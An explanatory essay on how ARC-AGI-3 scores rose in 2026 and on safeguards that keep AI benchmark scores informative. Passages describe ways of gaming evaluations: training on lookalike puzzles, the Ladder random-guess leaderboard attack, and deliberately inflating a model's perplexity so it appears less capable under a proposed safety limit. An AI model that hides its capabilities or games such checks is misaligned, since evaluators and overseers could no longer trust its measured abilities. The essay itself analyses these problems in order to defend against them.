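In March 2026 Chollet told *Fast Company* that he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models specifically for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate more. The forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* (wjfox, funkervogt and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage. Chollet called the method "preemptive brute forcing", meaning trying to guess every possible task beforehand.

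Chollet believes this, but the quoted passage gives no evidence for the sum. He also has a stake in the question, because his view that models are still poor at learning new things is easier to defend if OpenAI's score came from practice puzzles. The Foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, is more cautious. Its 20 April version, dated almost four weeks after Fast Company's article, still says the overfitting could have been incidental or intentional.

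A budget of $20 million is at least plausible for the training loop the Foundation describes, which involves millions of tasks. At the $2.20 per task that ARC Prize (2025) reported for Claude Opus 4.5, $20 million would pay for about 9 million attempts, and a company running its own model would pay less per attempt.

But OpenAI's spending could not explain why its competitors' scores also rose sharply in the second half of 2025. Either several companies trained their models heavily on similar puzzles, or general progress in reasoning accounted for a good part of the rise, and quite possibly both.

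The closest thing to a measurement of overfitting is the 15-point gap on ARC-AGI-1 between the o3 preview and the released o3. OpenAI had trained the preview on public puzzles but had not trained the released version directly on them.

If the missing training explains the entire gap, overfitting accounts for about one-fifth of the preview's improvement over GPT-4o. This may overestimate overfitting, because the two models differed in other ways, or underestimate it, because the released model's training data probably included some of the puzzles from the web. The comparison also covers a few hundred puzzles at most, and OpenAI had much longer to prepare for ARC-AGI-2 before its later models reached high scores.

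A system can also solve some of the puzzles without prior practice. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a program that starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It has 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in a typical language model, and scores at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, reaches 45% and 8%. These results don't show what a large model would score without practice. But since CompressARC can solve a fifth of ARC-AGI-1 without seeing any other puzzle, it would be wrong to assume that everything above GPT-4o's 5% came from training on similar tasks.

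The best way to measure overfitting would be to train the same model twice, once with ARC-style puzzles and once without, and test both on new puzzles. For a leading commercial model, only its developer could do this. ARC Prize sees a model's answers and sometimes its reasoning, but not its training data.

Outsiders may find the competition entries easier to check. Faisal reports that the top score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that the winning programs are open source. Those tasks never passed through a commercial model's servers, so such a leak can't explain the rise, although practice on similar puzzles could. Researchers could retrain a winning program without its artificial puzzles and see how much of the score remains. That would measure the effect of that practice on one small system, which may depend on it more than GPT-6 or Claude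 does.

Chollet told Fast Company that he expected companies to use the same approach on ARC-AGI-3, though he thought it would be harder and more expensive there.

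## ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 100% in eight months of 2026

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make that kind of preparation harder. When the test came out on 25 March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on its hidden games. On 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The designers had already written down what they thought models lacked and how companies might inflate their scores, so this rise is a test of both their foresight and their warnings.

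### Games without instructions

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. The possible moves are some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reflexes don't help.

In a game the Foundation calls cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out these controls and the aim, which is to reproduce the pattern at the top left. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played it in the spring. The model had identified what the first key did by its fourth move and had seen what the second did by its sixth, but it never combined these findings and scored 0%.

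Each game has several levels, starting with a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers kept out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also wanted every game to be new. As a rough check, they judged two games too similar if a single program that played both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

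To prevent lucky wins, they also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million moves. Random play was supposed to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels can be easier, and in one game random play beats the first level about once in 355 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for commercial models and 55 private ones for the competition. In the earlier grid tests, the public and hidden puzzles were alike, which is why generated practice puzzles were so useful. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them a wider range of mechanics that overlaps little with the public set.

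A developer who generates a million variations on the public games would therefore be practising for a somewhat different test. But all the games share the same grid, controls and level structure, so practice could still help a model learn how to approach them. Outsiders can't judge how much it would help, because they can't see the hidden games.

### How moves become a percentage

A model gets no credit for a level unless it completes it. If it does, its score is

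(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

To get the human number, the Foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks those who finished by the number of moves they used and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two.

Suppose that person needed 10 moves and the AI needed 100. The ratio is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, so the AI scores 1% for the level. With 20 moves it would have scored 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half marks would be too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves as a person.

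The 1% example comes from the Foundation's paper, but it couldn't happen in ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, which would be 50 here, and the model would score zero for the level. The lowest possible score for a completed level in these tests is therefore (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%.

A model that finished most levels slowly would have scored several percent in March, so one that scored 0.5% must have failed nearly every level. Each completed level scores at least 4%, so that model can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by how much each counts toward the total score.

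Those weights favour later levels. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one-fifteenth of the score and the last for five-fifteenths. A model that completes only the first four levels can score no more than 66.7%, however quickly it completes them.

The Foundation also limits the credit a model gets for using fewer moves than people, but the 20 April version of its paper gives two different limits. The text sets the maximum score for a level at 115%, while the formula caps the ratio of human moves to model moves at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. If a model reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and uses twice the human number of moves on the fifth, it scores 96.5% for the game by the formula and 85% by the text. In both versions, a game's score cannot exceed 100%.

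The 100% human score in ARC Prize's launch announcement means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* said that people ace the games easily, but OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the official formula, so a model at 100% is doing much better than a typical person.

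### The scores by date and harness

All scores in this table are for the semi-private games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
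| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results page gives only one score per model and doesn't label the harness. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably the adapter score, because it is much higher than the standard score.

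The same page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. That was probably a standard score as well, because ARC Prize began reporting scores from the second harness only in September. If so, the best standard score rose from 0.5% to 30% in four months, before memory features affected the official numbers.

The choice of harness also changes which model scores best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness but trails it by 2 points with the adapters.

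Many models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. In September and October, ARC Prize listed xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at up to 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. A good score on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee a good score on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 84% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 82% and 2.6%.

By the Foundation's original definition, no system has quite beaten the test. The paper requires a system to match human efficiency averaged across all the private games, in both hidden sets. Commercial models have played only the 55 semi-private games, so the 100% doesn't cover the other 55, though no result so far gives much reason to expect GPT-6.2 to do badly on them.

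### The dispute over harnesses

In March the Foundation said its official leaderboard would not use a harness. Every model received the same short prompt, which said it was playing a game and its goal was to win. The Foundation argued that a generally intelligent system "will not need task-specific external handholding", just as its human testers had started without any briefing.

The Duke team's harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, which seemed to support this rule. The Foundation also took the 97.1% as proof that the games' input format was not holding models back, because a model that scored so well through the same interface could evidently read the grid.

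OpenAI's July article challenged this second conclusion. A model may be able to read every frame but not remember how it interpreted earlier ones. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 42 frames at most.

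With the two memory settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a poor score, and its comparison didn't include the hidden games. But later results on those games, from three companies' models, show an effect in the same direction.

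The finding also casts doubt on part of ARC Prize's May analysis of 160 recordings, which described how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed. GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but repeatedly switched its guess about the type of game among Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize described this as a failure to compress its observations into a theory, but a model that lost its reasoning after every move might behave in much the same way.

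Forgetting can't explain all of it, though. In another game, Opus 4.7 beat the first level in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. It kept this theory in the second level and never recovered. A better memory would have preserved the mistake too.

When ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results in September, it said it would report both kinds of score from then on. Its reason was that the standard harness compares all companies' models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it.

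The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people because it preserves the model's reasoning, and human testers also remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. But ARC Prize can't see that reasoning, whereas it can read the notes in the standard harness.

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra also show how oddly the standard harness can behave.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
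|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, the model scored worse with reasoning set to low than with it turned off, possibly because a model with reasoning off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model set to low does some of its reasoning privately and then loses it. With the adapter, the setting hardly mattered. The scores in the standard column are therefore hard to read as a pure measure of how well the model understands unfamiliar games.

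### The 2026 competition

Commercial models couldn't enter the ARC Prize competition, which runs offline. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% on the private games. No one won the $700,000 grand prize.

Yi-Chia Chen came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Four teams passed the 85% that the prize had required since 2024, and they shared a $150,000 bonus. Across the two contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, up from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025, when there was only one contest.

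These results came from far smaller systems than GPT-6. Frieder describes one of the top entries, which ran a 176-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which is separate from the 25 public games. The agent tries a few moves to test an idea about a game, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that it can reread later. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but one of the team's two selected submissions used weights from reinforcement learning.

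Earlier in the year, simple systems had done best. According to ARC Prize, first place in the contest's first milestone prize, which covered entries up to 30 June, went to a Tufa Labs program that let a 27-billion-parameter model write and run Python as it played. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model perform worse, and it credited its gains to better base models and the ability to look at images. The third-placed entrant built a framework with many extra components but got its best score with all of them switched off.

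A result from the ARC-AGI-2 contest supports the opposite conclusion. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't have absorbed much general knowledge, so its ability presumably came almost entirely from training on grid puzzles. A developer can therefore score at least a third on that test through specialised training. No comparable figure exists for ARC-AGI-3.

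### What explains the rise

Memory settings account for some of the rise, but the models themselves must also have improved a great deal. The settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Argon's by nearly 48. The standard harness doesn't include them, yet the best score under it still rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Even with its memory on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games in July. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored over 96% at every effort setting on games that are supposed to be harder.

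The scoring formula makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, since a model that halves its moves on a level quadruples its score on that level. This effect is probably modest, because ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Most of the gain must therefore have come from completing more levels.

Zeng and colleagues' July harness gives a clue to what changed. Here are three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, all on the public games.

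| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% |
| Harness that makes the model write each game as a program | 95.4% |

Reruns helped Zeng and colleagues reach the last figure, but GPT-5.6 evidently had much of the necessary ability in July and used it only when the software made it do so.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the objects in a game, the rules that governed them and the moves it planned. ARC Prize also tested the model in a harness that let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, plus a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

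This resembles the history of ARC-AGI-1, where Greenblatt's search got a high score with GPT-4o months before o3 did far better without it. In both cases, a harness around an older model showed roughly what the next kind of model could do by itself. In July, the harness score of 95% was a better guide to future scores than the official score of 7.8%.

It is much harder to assess whether companies targeted the test, because nobody outside them knows what their models were trained on. Chollet expected companies to train on games that imitate the benchmark's, but in its September analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize didn't discuss whether OpenAI had done this.

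By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all passed 97%, while several other developers' models were at 10% or below, including some that did well on the grid puzzles. A few rich companies buying or generating a lot of practice games could produce that pattern, but those companies also have the strongest models at most other things.

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is also ambiguous. With the adapter, it used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, which includes the moves people spent learning how an unfamiliar game worked. A model would need less exploration if it had already played thousands of similar games, or if it were better at drawing conclusions from each move.

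Leaks are a less likely explanation. The semi-private games pass through the companies' servers, but the private games don't, and offline systems scored over 70% on the private games. That result doesn't rule out practice on similar games, because the entrants built their systems for this test.

Models also improved at research mathematics, where practice on ARC-AGI-3 lookalikes would hardly help, which is some evidence that the gain was not mostly practice at grid games. First Proof (2026) tests AI on research problems, and expert reviewers grade the answers. In October GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous batch. An academic team using a harness around the same model solved 9, for $1,888. But ten problems is a small sample, each batch has different problems, and an improvement of two is modest beside the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

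Better models probably explain most of the rise, and memory settings explain much of the gap between the best standard score and 100%. Some of the apparent improvement in the models could still come from practice on similar games, but the published evidence isn't enough to determine how much.

### What the designers had expected

In December 2025, three months before the launch, ARC Prize wrote of ARC-AGI-3, "we think it will require new ideas!" It said a system would need exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The March paper added that models were weak at revising their hypotheses and at planning under uncertainty.

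There was no prediction in either document of how long the test would last. ARC Prize set the competition's second milestone for 30 September and its final deadline for 2 November, so it must have expected the games to stay useful until the autumn. They did for offline systems, but GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% four weeks before the second milestone.

The prediction about new ideas is hard to judge. Keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history were not new, since OpenAI's products already did both in July. Having a model write a program to represent an unfamiliar world isn't especially new either. GPT-6 may well depend on some new idea in its training, but outsiders don't know of one. If any success can be attributed to unpublished ideas, nothing could have proved the prediction wrong.

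The designers were right that memory would matter. They listed it in December, and in their March paper they called managing long histories a central challenge. But they then tested models with a harness that discarded most of what the models had worked out, and the official scores partly reflected that choice for more than five months. Their forecast of a lot of progress on harnesses in 2026 also came true.

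They predicted efficiency less well, expecting AI to keep needing more moves than people. They made a similar mistake about ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 ARC Prize said that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was mostly engineering, while closing the gap in efficiency would take new science. The claim about accuracy looks very good a year later, when the best offline score had risen from 24% to 91% and a leading entrant attributed its results to many separate engineering choices. But those systems also had to run within the competition's tight limits on hardware and time, so engineering seems to have closed much of the efficiency gap too.

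### The invention gap and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" but said in the same article that it was not claiming the model was AGI. It had already taken this position when it launched the test. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real life mostly doesn't.

The organisers say AI still lacks the ability to invent, which is also a view they have held for some time. In December 2025 they wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still in the realm of science fiction, and the March paper said such machines were well out of reach. A year after the December statement, according to Faisal, the organisers accepted that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had stated them formally. They gave as an example the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. ARC-AGI-4,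 which they plan to release in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with really new ideas.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds. There are far too many possible arguments for anyone to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by trying them all. Finding one takes ideas about where to look, and those ideas have to be new if every known approach has failed. The organisers could answer that Alpöge may have supplied the new ideas, or that finding a proof is still different from thinking of a question worth asking.

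Both answers are reasonable, but a test of invention would need a way to tell these things apart and score them. In the first three versions of ARC-AGI, a computer could check every result, because it only had to determine whether a grid matched the answer or a level had ended. In September ARC Prize was still exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation.

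## Which safeguards keep a score informative

Developers can start preparing for ARC-AGI-4 as soon as the Foundation publishes example tasks. Designers can defend against this by making the hidden tasks differ in kind from the public ones, as the Foundation did with ARC-AGI-3. They have several other defences, but most stop one kind of preparation and do little about the rest.

### Questions written after training ended

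A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. For this reason, the coding benchmark *LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps adding new programming problems, which lets anyone compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training data ended.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs can help show whether a drop on newer problems reflects contamination or just harder problems. Suppose model A's training data end in March and model B's in September. If A's scores fall on problems published from April onward and B's only on those from October onward, difficulty is a poor explanation, because both models were tested on the same problems. *LiveCodeBench* reports that its evaluations detected contamination, along with possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older set of programming problems.

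The supply of fresh problems is limited, so a test that uses only problems newer than the latest model may have just 60. With so few, a model that has a 50% chance of solving each one will often score 6 or 7 percentage points too high or too low by chance.

Software can produce new questions faster than people can. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach to coding problems, and *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) extends it to questions about text, images and audio. Generated questions can be faulty, so in the 2026 project people checked every reference answer with help from GPT-6.1 Sol. They looked for wrong answers, unanswerable questions, and multiple-choice questions with two correct options. Two reviewers also checked 50 questions from each benchmark to see whether they required the intended ability.

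Fresh questions block copied answers, but practice on similar problems still helps.

### The Ladder

Competition organisers often let entrants test repeatedly against the same hidden set of questions. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* how an entrant who knows nothing about the subject can exploit this.

Suppose the hidden set has 4,000 yes-or-no answers. The entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every question. The vote adds up the lists' very slight advantages over chance. By a standard approximation, the combined list will score about 61% on the leaderboard, but it would score 50% on any other questions. When Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a leaderboard that reported scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle's did, it produced a badly inflated score.

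Their remedy is to tell entrants less:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and publishes a team's first score.
2. The organiser scores each later submission privately and compares it with the team's best published score.
3. If the new score is better by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it as the new best.
4. If not, the team just sees its old best score again.

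With a one-point margin, a team whose published score is 80% will still see 80% if its next program gets 80.6%. A program that gets 81.3% will raise the published score to 81%, and one that then gets 81.9% will leave it there. The random-guess attack now fails because nearly every list of guesses returns the same number, so the team can't tell which lists were slightly better. The published score can rise only about 100 times, however many programs the team submits.

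For *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's expression by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.26.

A good margin is hard to choose beforehand, so a second version of the Ladder sets one automatically. A new program has to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If two programs get different results on 20 of 120 tasks, the new one must win at least 13 of those 20 for its score to change.

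Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Entrants had done little overfitting in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm when there is little overfitting to prevent. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack.

The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is also weak unless a test has many questions. For 120 tasks (the size of ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets) and 100 submissions, the formula allows a worst-case error of more than 60 points, though the actual error would almost certainly be much smaller.

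Entrants can get around the simplest version of the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that privately tests 27 versions of a model would have much the same advantage if the organiser treated each version as a separate entrant. The Ladder also doesn't correct for practice on similar tasks, because a program with more practice really is better at the hidden tasks.

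### The same practice for every model

Researchers can instead accept that models have practised and try to equalise the amount of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this by fine-tuning every model before testing it, which requires a set of practice examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids that requirement by using reinforcement learning to adapt each model when it takes the test.

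Before this step, two tests of mathematical reasoning, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models differently. Afterwards the rankings agreed much better, which is encouraging because the two tests require similar skills. This agreement doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, since both tests could now favour whichever models respond best to this kind of training.

Briefly training models for a benchmark before testing them may not cancel the advantage of a model whose training data was chosen to suit that benchmark from the start. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how a developer can score documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on only the top 10%. Outsiders also can't usually retrain the best commercial models, so the companies would have to cooperate.

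### Many benchmarks in one index

A developer who targets one benchmark will barely affect an average of 40. Simple averages don't work well here, though, because models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model. The method comes from educational testing. In its basic form:

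log-odds of success = slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty)

The slope describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with ability. Suppose it is 1 for two hypothetical benchmarks. On the easy one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is about 2 units of ability ahead of A. On the hard one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is about 2 units ahead of B. C must then be about 4 units ahead of A, even though A and C never took the same test.

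Epoch's published index rescales these units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. The index's results don't seem to depend much on which benchmarks it includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Both indices would also rise if developers targeted all the popular benchmarks at once.

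The index is relevant to the claim that ARC-AGI-1 alone identified the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models were emerging. Finding this didn't require anyone to guess what models lacked. But the estimated date is five months before o1-preview came out, and a change in a trend can only be found with later data, so the index couldn't have given a warning. It also doesn't show which ability improved, which is the main thing a test like ARC-AGI-1 can add.

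### Right every time

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, tests whether models can answer easy questions reliably. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to answer and surprising for a leading model to fail.

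Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the exam's 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Memorising one answer or getting lucky once therefore doesn't help much.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. A stricter rule lowers any score. A model with an independent 97% chance on each answer gets four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. So the drop isn't necessarily evidence of a weakness that the single-try score missed.

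Requiring consistent success distinguishes models better than accepting a single success in several tries. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models in detail. All 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, which made the test look saturated, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Developers could still practise on similar families of questions, especially as about a fifth of the test is public. Google is already looking for more questions through a three-week contest, with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Practice may help less on the hardest questions, because 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

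### Perplexity as a limit

Companies usually want a high benchmark score, but in November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would give them a reason to look worse than they are.

The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that came next, and average over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and its exponential is the perplexity. Lower is better for both. If a model always gives the right token a 50% chance, its log-perplexity is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

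In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models on a fixed, hidden sample of its code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

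Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, including that it's easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks a company could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model.

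Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in real text.

Everyone would notice that, but a subtler version could work. Suppose a company trains a model to give a one-in-a-million chance to some unimportant group of tokens making up 1% of the text. Each of these tokens adds about 13.8 to the sum, so the average rises by about 0.138. At the recent rate of progress, that would make the model look almost 11 months less advanced than it is. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

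Perplexity also misses much of what makes reasoning models better. In Kaplan's figures, as 凤凰网科技 relays them, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage of training that perplexity measures. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the higher-scoring o3. ARC-AGI-1 did much better here, since it showed o3's advance more clearly than any other model's.

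A limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, reasoning models with public weights have improved about half as fast as the best such models have overall. But companies facing a limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to, and considers that a riskier way to make models more capable.

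Even honest comparisons between companies require care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Measuring perplexity per character instead would remove most of this problem. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect that people would notice the worst gaming and that companies could amend the standard. Kaplan would track other measures alongside loss, including a finished model's overall capability and its ability to evade monitoring.

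### Reading a newly announced score

No single safeguard covers every kind of preparation, so it helps to check a new score in roughly this order:

1. Find out exactly what produced the number: which set of tasks, which version of the model, which harness, at what cost, and who ran the test. Many surprising scores become less surprising at this point.
2. Look for the highest score an honest system could get. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be a reason for suspicion.
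3. Count the tasks and the attempts. A three-point lead on 120 tasks means very little, and even less if the company tested 20 versions and published the best.
4. Ask what the developer did to prepare. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that companies should publish how much of a test appeared in their training data. If they don't, a model's scores on questions newer than its training data are the best substitute.
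5. See whether the model also improved on other tests of the same skill, preferably ones that few developers care about.
6. Only then compare the score with people's, and check whether the human figure describes an average person, an expert or a whole group.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Designers could have avoided some of the arguments about whether they foresaw breakthroughs by writing down more specific predictions before testing began.

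Predictions often don't specify which capabilities would confirm them. Pachocki's article, for example, predicts "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". That is honest, but it means almost any impressive new ability could later count as a success.

A designer could instead register a probability that some system will pass a given score by a given date, with the harness and the cost per task fixed. A designer with a theory about what models lack should also name changes that would *not* count as supplying it. For ARC-AGI-1, that would have meant saying in advance whether fine-tuning on each puzzle counted as program synthesis. The designer should also predict which kinds of task models will solve first, and which other tests' scores will rise at the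 same time. If the Foundation believes that ARC-AGI-4 will measure invention, it could name some achievements outside the test that it expects to see only after scores rise.

Researchers already take similar precautions. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, registered its protocol in advance. Its main analysis uses Epoch's index, and two of its findings pointed in the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis's index instead. A less formal example is the blog post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, which was published early, in a less polished state than planned, so that readers could check its trends against GPT-5 and some new METR results when those came out.

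Designers also need a baseline forecast to compare their own predictions against. Epoch AI makes a naive one by extending the trend in its index. It assumes that the best models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. Once a few models have taken a new test, designers can use Epoch's method to estimate the test's difficulty and convert this trend into expected scores.

The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a designer gives a 10% chance that any system will pass 50% on a new test within a year, while a forecast based on the trend gives 60%. If a system passes 50%, the designer's penalty is 0.81 and the trend forecast's is 0.16. If none does, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.36. One result could be luck, but consistently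 beating the trend forecast over a dozen such questions would be good evidence of foresight.
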